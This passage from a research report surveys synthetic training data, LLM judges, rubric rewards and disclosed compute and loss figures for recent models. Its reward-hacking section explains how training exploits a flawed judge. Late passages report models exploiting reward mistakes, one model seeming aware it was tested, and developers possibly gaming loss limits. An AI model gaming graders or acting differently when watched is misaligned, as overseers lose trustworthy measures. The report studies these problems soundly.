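where r is the number of solutions per question and P_max is a ceiling set by the questions and the teacher. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the teacher, students were still improving at 32 solutions. With a weaker teacher, one of the two students had stopped improving by 16.

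Adding new real questions worked about as well as adding solutions to the original questions when the training set was small, and better when it was large. With the number of examples held equal, adding solutions to the original questions worked better than adding machine-written variants of them. The variants' apparent benefit came only from making the training set larger. This doesn't contradict the SynthLLM result, because a web page contains more material for new questions than a single exercise does. Qin and colleagues also compared ways of writing questions with each other, not with extra solutions.

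### Writing out the unstated reasoning

Authors leave out most of the thinking behind a text. A web page on a statistical method might tell readers to centre their data first, without explaining that otherwise the average distorts the measured variance. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, had GPT-4o-mini write this kind of missing explanation before each passage of a few sentences. They then continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, for 8 billion tokens. Every version but one used the same 480 million tokens of mathematical web text:

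| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Fresh pages, no repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Pages rewritten in four styles | 11.1% | 12.4% |
| Pages rewritten with reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original pages with added thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Training with the added thoughts produced scores more than twice as high as training on 8 billion tokens of fresh human text. But GPT-4o-mini is far stronger at mathematics than TinyLlama, so some of the gain is distillation. Part of the gain also depended on letting TinyLlama write such thoughts during the test. When it had to reason in ordinary text, its MATH score was 20.3 percent.

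Ruan and colleagues then had the model write its own thoughts. They first trained it on a small set of pages with thoughts by GPT-4o-mini. For each passage in a separate set of 1.9 billion tokens, the model wrote four possible thoughts, and each got a weight:

w = p(thought, passage) / q(thought | passage)

The numerator is the probability that the model writes the thought and then the passage, given only the text before them. The denominator is the probability that it writes the thought when it can see the passage. Dividing by this probability corrects for thoughts that the model produces very often. A thought therefore scores well if it would have been reasonable beforehand and makes the author's next sentences easier to predict. The program picks one of the four thoughts at random in proportion to these weights. Ruan and colleagues retrained the original model on the pages with the chosen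 thoughts, and the improved model wrote the next set of thoughts.

MATH scores rose for three rounds, and for four when the models were fine-tuned before testing. GSM8K scores levelled off after the second round. Unusually, the method uses the human text itself as the verifier, so it needs no answer key and could in principle work in any subject that people write about. However, a thought that helps predict a sentence isn't necessarily sound reasoning, and the experiments covered only mathematical text and a small model.

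*Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) tested adding reasoning to text on a larger scale, with up to 100 billion training tokens. It reports better results from the same text across several model sizes, especially on tasks that need reasoning. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model inserts thoughts into text for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL.

### Stretching a fixed supply of text

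Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured how much human text these methods can replace. They gave a 300-million-parameter model only 200 million tokens of web text, but as much training compute as it could use. Llama 3.1 8B wrote up to 32 additions to each document. Their measure was data efficiency, which is how many times as much human text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss.

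Rewriting every document 32 times produced about 18 machine tokens for each human one, but helped only as much as having 1.48 times as much human text. Further rewrites would probably have added little. Joining all the versions of a document into one long "megadoc", with the original at the end, raised the factor to 1.64. Splitting the original into pieces and inserting reasoning between them, a method that follows Ruan and colleagues but omits their selection step, raised it to 1.80.

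The long documents seem to work mainly by delaying overfitting. The model could train for five times as many steps with them as with separate rewrites. When Kim and colleagues used the training settings that suited separate rewrites, the long documents still helped, but their advantage no longer grew with the number of additions.

Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, got larger gains by training the rewriter as well. Their system, SynPro, rephrases documents and turns them into tasks such as questions or comparisons. Reinforcement learning rewards the rewriter for good writing, faithfulness to the source, and text that teaches the model something it hasn't learned. Whenever pretraining stops improving the model, SynPro updates the rewriter, which then produces a new batch of text.

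Yu and Xiong gave their models a tenth of the compute-optimal amount of text. On nine tests of knowledge and common sense, matching their 400-million-parameter model took 5.2 times as much fresh text as matching a model trained by simply repeating the limited text. For their 1.1-billion-parameter model, it took 3.7 times as much. The larger model averaged 55.8 percent, compared with 51.7 percent for repetition and 55.6 percent for training on entirely fresh text.

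SynPro beat fresh text by 5 points on CommonsenseQA but trailed it by more than 3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Turning documents into tasks may have made the training text more like some of the tests. Only 35 percent of the tasks the rewriter wrote before its training were faithful to the source, compared with 96 percent afterwards. Removing the faithfulness reward cut the factor from 5.2 to 2.1.

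Both studies used a rewriter that had been trained on much more text than the model it was helping to train. Kim and colleagues used Llama 3, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times the 200 million they counted. SynPro's rewriter started from OLMo2-1B-Instruct. Kim and colleagues argue that their gains aren't just distillation, because a student five times larger benefited more from the same rewriter. If the rewriter were only transferring information from its own training, a stronger student should benefit less.

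Two other experiments didn't use a stronger model to supply knowledge. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, a 300-million-parameter model wrote text without any prompt, and a new model of the same size, trained on a mixture of this text and the original human text, did better than the first. This is compatible with the data processing inequality, because the first model hadn't extracted everything in the human text. The second model probably combines what two separately trained models would have learned. Kim and colleagues found support for this in 2026. When they pooled the predictions of many models, training the models on their own unprompted text no longer helped, but rewriting documents still did.

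In the more relevant test, Roberts and colleagues pretrained a rewriter on a fixed set of 5 billion human tokens, then used its rewrites to train a model of the same size with more compute. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, this gave a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. For the largest model, repeating the human text began to hurt performance after three passes, while the best mixture with rewrites did better at every compute budget. This is the strongest evidence that rewriting can get more out of a fixed supply of human text without a more capable model to do the rewriting.

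### Varied solutions before reinforcement learning

Machine-made text can also prepare a model for RL. RRV and colleagues had a small Llama model solve school problems by different strategies, then trained it on those solutions (mid-training) before starting RL. With RL alone, the model's average pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks fell to 44.2 percent, from 46.3 percent before any training. With mid-training on up to 16 solutions per problem, it was 48.1 percent after RL. Mid-training therefore prevented the narrowing that RL often causes and raised the score slightly above the original model's.

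Variety of solutions mattered more than the number of problems. Sixteen approaches to each of 463 problems gave better results than one solution to each of 7,408 problems, with the same total number of examples. Training on varied solutions with wrong answers left the model worse after RL than no mid-training, so the method still depends on the human answer key.

The benefits extended beyond mathematics. On a test of assigning people to teams based on a written story, the prepared models scored about 39 percent, compared with 23 percent for models given ordinary RL. A judging model also classified solutions as combining several strategies more often after RL, in 57 percent of cases rather than 23 percent.

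### How many years each gain buys

If compute quadruples every year, the compute-optimal rule implies that demand for text doubles every year. A method that makes human text k times as useful then postpones the shortage by log₂ k years, which is one year for a factor of two and two years for a factor of four.

| Method | Gain (k) | Years bought |
|---|---|---|
| 32 separate rewrites per document | 1.48 | 0.6 |
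| Rewrites joined into one document | 1.64 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning inserted into documents | 1.80 | 0.8 |
| Stronger regularisation, larger models | 2.29 | 1.2 |
| SynPro, 1.1-billion model | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Five regularised models pooled | 3.75 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited model size and pooling (extrapolated) | 5.17 | 2.4 |
| SynPro, 400-million model | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| One third rewritten, unfiltered web text | 5 to 10 | 2.3 to 3.3 |
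| GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, mathematics only | at least 17 | at least 4.1 |

The last figure comes from comparing 480 million tokens with the 8 billion fresh tokens they outperformed, and an unknown part of it is due to GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge. By the same arithmetic, the 16-fold reduction in problems needed that RRV and colleagues found would amount to four years, but only for the problems used in mid-training. SynthLLM has no comparable figure because its scaling curves don't compare synthetic questions with human ones.

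Developers can't add these years together, because many of the methods draw on the same unused information. Rewriting does add to the benefit of pooling models. If the factors of 1.80 and 5.17 multiplied in full, the total would be about 9.3, or 3.2 years. That would move Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate of when demand will meet supply from 2028 to 2031.

A bigger change would need a better exponent. *Pre-training under infinite compute* fits the loss on D tokens of human text as A/D^α + E. If a new method lowers A but leaves α and E alone, it saves the same factor at every scale:

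k = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α)

All three training recipes in that paper, from the ordinary one to pooled models, had an α of 0.23 to 0.24 and nearly the same E. The gain was therefore close to a constant factor, which delays the data shortage once.

Suppose instead that a method doubled α from 0.24 to 0.48. An improvement that used to take twice as much text would then take only 1.41 times as much. A developer with eight times as much text in reserve as it now uses would run out after six years instead of three, and every later improvement would also need less text. But to sustain this pace of improvement, human text would still have to grow by 41 percent a year, much faster than it does.

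The factor k could also keep growing as developers spend more compute on machine-made text, but it would have to double every year to keep up with demand. Inserted reasoning comes closest to providing a gain that grows this way. Its advantage in loss over separate rewrites grew from 0.02 with 4 additions per document to 0.07 with 32, but even then it was worth less than doubling the text.

SynPro's results suggest the opposite. For the 400-million-parameter model, the factor was 8.6 with 15 percent of the compute-optimal amount of text, 5.2 with 10 percent and 3.4 with 5 percent. The runs also differed in length, but if the pattern holds, the method helps least when text is scarcest. If supply stayed fixed and demand doubled every year, a developer would go from 10 percent to 5 percent in one year.

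The scaling law that Roberts and colleagues fitted can't settle whether synthetic data lets training compute grow faster than human-provided data. It includes a penalty for repeating human text but none for rewriting the same page repeatedly, and it uses one exponent for every mixture. Their fixed supply of 5 billion tokens was 3,000 times smaller than Llama 3's training set. A rewriter trained on trillions of tokens would be far more capable and might extract more from each page than these small models did.

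## Tasks whose answers cannot be checked automatically

Rewriting can increase the supply of text in any subject, but reasoning training also needs a way to grade answers. In mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a set of tests can often grade them in seconds and at little cost, and a proof checker applies the same standard to strong and weak models. There is no such automatic check for a legal brief or a treatment plan.

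A simple program often cannot check the answers even to exam questions. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined two large Chinese collections of such questions. Fixed rules could check the answers to only 60.3 percent of the school mathematics questions and 45.4 percent of the college questions, which came from at least 48 subjects, including medicine, law and economics.

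### Comparing an answer with a reference

A second language model can judge the answers. In Su and colleagues' method, the judge is given the question, a reference answer and the last step of the student model's solution, and decides whether the two answers match. If the reference is "demand falls" and the student model writes "people will buy less at every price", a competent judge accepts the answer, although a program that searches for the reference text would reject it. The judge only needs to recognise that two answers mean the same thing, which doesn't require being able to solve the problem.

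They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from each collection:

| Grader during training | School mathematics | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Program that looks for the reference text | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| Small trained judge | 63.0% | 28.1% |

The small judge has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 160,000 verdicts by Qwen2.5-72B. It also worked on two collections it hadn't been trained on, which hold about 1.4 million questions and answers from educational websites and exams. On these, student models trained with the judge scored about 10 points higher than those trained with the program. Bengio and colleagues called training separate verifiers for hard-to-check fields "largely theoretical", and this judge worked because every question came with an answer.

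Qwen2.5-72B also graded the final tests, so a pattern in the answers that led it to grade them too highly could have raised both the reward and the test score. Its grades closely matched GPT-4o's, which makes a large error less likely, although two models can make the same mistakes.

*RLPR* (2025) does without a judge but still needs a reference answer. Its reward is the probability the student gives that answer after writing out its reasoning, much like the weights Ruan and colleagues used to select thoughts.

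### Turning a rubric into a score

Good medical advice has several parts, and a single yes or no misses most of them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric, or scoring guide, for each question. A judge then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + … + w_k)

where c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight.

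One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. With the weights from their training runs, the rubric looks roughly like this:

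| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 |
| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 |
| Explains why a partial dose comes first | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 |
| Interprets the test result behind the formula | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 5.3. An answer that recommends 150 mEq, explains the partial dose and mentions the risk, but shows no calculation, gets 2.6/5.3 = 0.49. An answer that calculates 780 correctly, shows its steps, uses the right data and recommends the whole amount can get 2.4/5.3 = 0.45. The two rewards are close, even though the rubric is supposed to prevent the second recommendation. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights can be brittle, and got better results when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10.

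The student model was again Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Compared with training on marks from a judge that had no rubric, training with rubrics produced relative gains of up to 31 percent on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 7 percent on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of that gain may come from the student learning to write answers that this judge scores highly. The smaller GPQA gain is better evidence because the test is multiple-choice.

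Another experiment compared human rubrics with machine-written ones, using 3,500 HealthBench questions for training and 1,000 for testing:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge with neither rubric nor reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine rubrics, written without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Human rubrics | 34.8% |
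| Machine rubrics, written from reference answers | 35.9% |

A machine can apparently replace the person who writes the rubric more easily than the person who supplies the answer. In a test by Gunjal and colleagues, the student model scored 34.2 percent when GPT-4o wrote the rubrics without reference answers, only 0.6 points less than with human rubrics. This result weakens their conclusion that expert guidance is crucial. With rubrics by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same size as the student, the score was 31.9 percent. A model may therefore be able to write usable rubrics for its own training, though GPT-4o-mini did the judging in this test.

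Including machine-written warnings about likely mistakes left the score unchanged at 37.2 percent. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because predicting a model's worst mistakes often takes human experience in the field.

In 2026, researchers have used rubrics both alongside exact checks and in place of them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work in which combining the two worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that an answer key would accept because the final answer is right. Some of the newest work still relies on specialists, as Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) do in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*.

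Generating suitable problems automatically is also harder without a checker. In mathematics, a generator can aim for problems that the student model solves some of the time. Yu and colleagues point out that open-ended tasks have no such measure of difficulty, so a generator may alternate between tasks that are trivial and tasks that are far too hard.

### How training exploits a weak judge

In reward hacking, training raises the score without improving the answers. This can happen because judges are easy to mislead. Yu and colleagues tested nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or tone could lead a judge to prefer the wrong answer. Guessing would be right half the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 36 percent of the time without a rubric and 75 percent with one. GPT-4o-mini, the judge in the medical experiments, went from 37 to 64 percent. The best result with a rubric was 84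 percent, by gpt-oss-120b, while two models built for judging reached only 65 percent.

The examples were chosen to be misleading, so judges should make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. But training makes the answers that the judge overrates more common, so the model's answers don't stay ordinary.

GRPO, the method used for DeepSeek-R1, makes this worse because the judge's small errors determine what the model learns when its answers are all about equally good. GRPO divides each score's difference from the average by the spread of the scores. Suppose 15 of 16 answers score 0.90 and the last scores 0.92 only because it is longer. The longer answer gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as the only correct solution among 16 attempts at a mathematics problem.

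More compute also gives the model more chances to find a flaw in the judge. A trick that turns up once in a million attempts has a 1 percent chance of appearing in a run of 10,000 attempts. In a run of 5.3 million attempts, as long as R1-Zero's, it would appear about five times. If each update raised the odds of the trick by 10 percent, it would be in fewer than 2 percent of answers after 100 updates, but in half of them after 145 and in 99 percent after 193. A judge that looks reliable in a short experiment can therefore ruin a longer run, which is why DeepSeek used its helpfulness judge only near the end of training.

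Su and colleagues measured what happens when training against a flawed grader goes on for longer. They compared the program that looks for the reference text with their trained judge on up to 100,000 questions:

| Training questions | Mathematics, program | Mathematics, judge | College subjects, program | College subjects, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 40,000 | 62.1% | 64.1% | 24.0% | 32.4% |
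| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 80,000 | 61.4% | 64.8% | 18.0% | 34.6% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

When the program graded answers, five times as much training lowered the college score most of the way back to the untrained model's 15.0 percent. In mathematics, where the program could check more of the answers, the score declined later. The program rewards any answer that contains the reference text and rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so a model can earn more reward by changing its wording without knowing more. Su and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, and they don't report the reward during training, so we can't tell from the table whether the reward kept rising as accuracy fell.

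The trained judge remained effective over the whole range. But its teacher model graded the test, so these scores wouldn't show a weakness that both models share. The run was also small, at 100,000 questions.

Users have complained of similar behaviour in released models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression and has not been measured.

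### Does skill in mathematics and code carry over?

Developers could avoid weak judges if training on mathematics and code also made models better at law, medicine and writing. Some skill carries over to nearby subjects. Absolute Zero's programming tasks improved performance in mathematics, and Cheng and colleagues found that training on mathematics helped a Qwen model with a planning puzzle. With Gemma 3, training on mathematics often hurt performance in other areas.

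There is little controlled evidence for more distant subjects. One comparison in Su and colleagues' results provides little evidence about transfer because the weaker model may have had a problem with the format or length of its answers. That model, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 mostly on reasoning problems, scored 21.7 percent on the college subjects, while the much smaller Qwen model scored up to 35.0 percent after training on such questions with a judge. But the distilled model also scored 26.6 percent on school mathematics, below the 43.4 percent the small model scored before any training, which suggests the problem with its answers.

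Results for released models are mixed. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far short of matching its concrete approaches. This comparison measures resemblance to what people did next, so a better idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss.

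Office work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

None of these tests isolates the effect of training on mathematics and code, because released models also train on much other material. The models' successes could come from expert data in the same field, and their failures don't prove that nothing carried over from mathematics and code. The tests do show that strong scores in checkable subjects don't guarantee good judgement elsewhere.

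### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested such judgement directly by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

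The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the margin of error is about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models at working as agents. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap.

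The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* (2026), a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other while the models had not, and one of the benchmark's creators agreed that the human side would be more fairly described as "pairs of researchers, after a discussion". Another reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

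The human scores would also be difficult to train on because the researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, they agreed only 53 percent of the time, barely more than chance. Discussion and a filter for confidence raised agreement to 68 percent, and requiring a two-point gap in the scores raised it to 77 percent. To train a judge on such preferences, a developer would have to pay several experts for each comparison and discard many of the results.

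It is also unclear how much the gains from such training would carry over to other tasks. In the same discussion, the benchmark's co-creator doubted that improving on one hard-to-check benchmark helps much on others, because models would probably already be much stronger if it did.

### When feedback is slow or expensive

Models do much better at research when they can run experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open problems in AI development. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a second AI agent wrote the code. To reach the same results as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, the best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37). Anthropic built AI agents to fix safety failures such as deception, and chose failures that a benchmark can measure. Both projects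 used tests to determine what worked, whereas the models in *TASTE* had to predict a human judgement from the proposals alone.

People can therefore test whether a research idea is good by trying it, but this takes time and money. In AI research, a company can get much of this feedback by using compute. Each attempt in *TasteVal* could use up to 40 hours on an H100 chip, or at most about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, so 10^26 FLOP would be enough for roughly 700,000 attempts.

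More chips don't make cells in a laboratory grow faster. If each experiment takes a week, a company running 1,000 laboratory stations without a break would need 5,300 weeks, or about a century, to collect as many results as R1-Zero had graded attempts. A better learning method could work with far fewer results, and a model can use compute to choose its experiments well, but the number of observations grows only as fast as laboratory capacity. A simulator can replace some experiments, but only if people already know enough about the subject to make it accurate.

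Laboratory results can also be hard to grade. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026), which introduces a test of 100 routine tasks, describes everyday laboratory work as full of failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A failed experiment may mean that the idea was wrong or that someone contaminated the sample, and a model that treats every failure as a wrong answer will learn to avoid some good ideas. In longer projects, as Yu and colleagues note, the standard for success may become clear only after extensive experimentation, so a developer can't always write the grader in advance.

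## What the compute and performance of released models show

Most of the experiments so far used small models and little compute. The leading developers train with far more compute but publish little about it. The few figures they have disclosed give a fair idea of how much compute reasoning training takes and how quickly capability has grown, but much less idea of why it has grown.

### How much compute reasoning training takes

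When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, it presented a graph of scores on the AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute. The graph showed o3 with ten times the compute of o1, which had come out four months earlier. OpenAI didn't say which kind of training compute the graph counted. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI inferred that it covered only reasoning training, because an early version of o1 scored about 25 percent with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, and a model with so little training in total could hardly do competition mathematics.

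For three other models, Epoch AI could estimate absolute amounts:

| Model | Compute for reasoning training | Share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOP | about 20% |
| NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10^23 FLOP | under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10^20 FLOP | under 0.01% |

The last two models are weak evidence of what a leading developer needs, because both learned from solutions written by other reasoning models before reinforcement learning. One learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions and the other from those of OpenAI's o3-mini.

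The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 now looks much too high. It is based on the assumption that the model generated about two trillion tokens during training. DeepSeek reports 5.3 million attempts for R1-Zero, so each attempt would have needed almost 380,000 tokens. At a more plausible 10,000 tokens per attempt, R1-Zero's run would have generated 53 billion tokens and used about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or half a percent of pretraining compute. R1 went through further rounds of training, but they would have to be dozens of times longer than R1-Zero's run to make up the difference. Khatri and colleagues' figure of 3.75 percent for R1-Zero is between the two estimates, possibly because it compares chip time rather than FLOP, and chips perform fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they train on it.

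DeepSeek reported a larger share for DeepSeek-V3.2, released in late 2025. Post-training, meaning everything after pretraining, used more than 10 percent as much compute as pretraining and included machine-made tasks for AI agents. If the percentages are comparable, the share roughly tripled in a year, which is fast but much slower than the growth from o1 to o3.

### A forecast of slower growth

Epoch AI expected the rapid growth in reasoning training compute to end soon. If this compute started near R1's level and kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would match that of the largest training runs by 2026. After that, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months, and progress in reasoning might slow too. Epoch AI also warned that developers might run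 short of suitable problems before they ran short of chips.

The first part of the forecast must be at least roughly right. Compute that grows tenfold every four months grows a millionfold in two years. Even starting from the lower estimate for R1, it would have reached about 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2026, some thirty times the largest run that Epoch AI lists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that companies were working quickly to raise their spending on reasoning training to hundreds of millions of dollars and beyond, which Epoch AI equated with more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP for all of their training.

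Progress did not slow with it. Epoch AI had allowed for this possibility, since better data or algorithms might have caused most of the earlier gains.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

The best evidence on what happens after pretraining comes from a debate about safety. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use such figures to agree on when to slow down. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the same data for Claude in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He argued that loss alone would be a poor way to decide when to slow down, partly because it is measured before reinforcement learning begins.

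Kaplan set the losses beside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The fullest account of the numbers is 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in Chinese:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
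| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

"Claude 3.6" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each company measured loss on its own data and in its own units, so losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Index scores are also safer to compare within a company, because Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal settings and OpenAI's models with public ones.

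The three Sonnets predict text equally well, and so do GPT-4o, o1 and o3, yet the last model in each family is far more capable than the first. The models in each family probably share a pretrained model or use very similar ones. If so, capability rose by 10 points in one family and 22 in the other while the human text stayed about the same. Of everything disclosed about commercial models, this comparison comes closest to a test that holds human input fixed, but it fixes only the text. Neither company has said how many problems, demonstrations and graders it added between these models, or who made them.

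The smallest gain may be noise. In Epoch AI's public version of the index, the October 2024 Sonnet scores 134.3, with an interval from about 130 to 139, and its predecessor's score of 130 is around the bottom of that interval. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 140.5 is less likely to reflect noise, although much of that model's improvement on mathematics and science tests depended on far longer answers.

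GPT-4.5, by contrast, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower, so a limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. GPT-4.5 still beat GPT-4o by 10 points, so pretraining was still helping. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability, but a high loss doesn't rule out greater ability.

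The OpenAI figures also allow a rough estimate of how much RL compute raises scores. From o1 to o3, reasoning compute rose tenfold and the score rose 6.5 points. At that rate, fourfold growth in compute each year would add about 4 points a year. Anthropic's models gained 29 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 22 a year. The estimate rests on only one pair of models from another company, and o3 surely also had better methods and data than o1, which would make the true effect of compute even smaller. Unless Anthropic's reasoning compute grew much faster than fourfold a year, most of the 22 points must have come from something else.

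Loss and index score were also only loosely connected in the 2026 models. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248, while the index score rose from 169.9 to 174.6. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 177.4 with a loss of 0.243. An unreleased model from August had a lower loss, 0.238, but also a lower score, 175.8.

Kaplan also objects that developers under a limit could make the loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers never see the raw model. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining. Such choices affect the loss even when nobody is gaming it, so small differences should be read with caution. Kaplan's other objection is that developers might pretrain smaller models and apply more RL, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and with intensive training a model can learn to exploit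 a reward mistake in any one of them. Among four recent Claude models that went through the same kind of later training, those with stronger pretraining showed less misbehaviour in automated tests, with scores from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, since the largest model also seemed the most aware that it was being tested.

### Less training compute than outsiders assumed

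On the day of Kaplan's post, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders had overestimated the compute behind Claude. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with far less, and that these included some models that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish credited algorithms for much of the recent gain.

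"Most" allows for exceptions. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the first Fable 5. "Most" also includes small models, which need less compute anyway.

Still, the growth looks slower than the industry's trend. Willison (2025) reports Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At the prices Epoch AI used for DeepSeek-V3, $30 million buys about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If training compute had grown fivefold a year from there, it would have passed 10^26 FLOP around April 2026.

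A training run of this size needs only a small share of the available human text. Under the compute-optimal rule, 10^26 FLOP requires about 18 trillion tokens, or 6 percent of the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimated were available. Even with ten times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, it requires only 58 trillion. Most of these Claude models could therefore have learned from human text alone without exhausting the supply, though the best text alone might not have been enough. Their success is only weak evidence that training can keep improving once human text has run out, because their developer had probably not reached that point.

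Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, because research itself is becoming more productive. But 机器之心 adds that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it. It isn't clear whether the disclosed totals include the compute that generated synthetic text for pretraining. If they don't, a company could be using a lot of compute to generate data even though its final run looks small. Epoch AI raised a similar problem in 2025, when it noted that the experiments to find out which problems and rewards work might use far more compute than the training run itself.

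### Pretraining loss starts to fall faster

By the end of 2024, many observers believed that pretraining had stopped producing large gains. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* argued that Anthropic and OpenAI would have sold their largest new models, at whatever price, if the models had been dramatically better. Another explanation at the time was that Anthropic had held back its large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, and was using it to improve its smaller ones.

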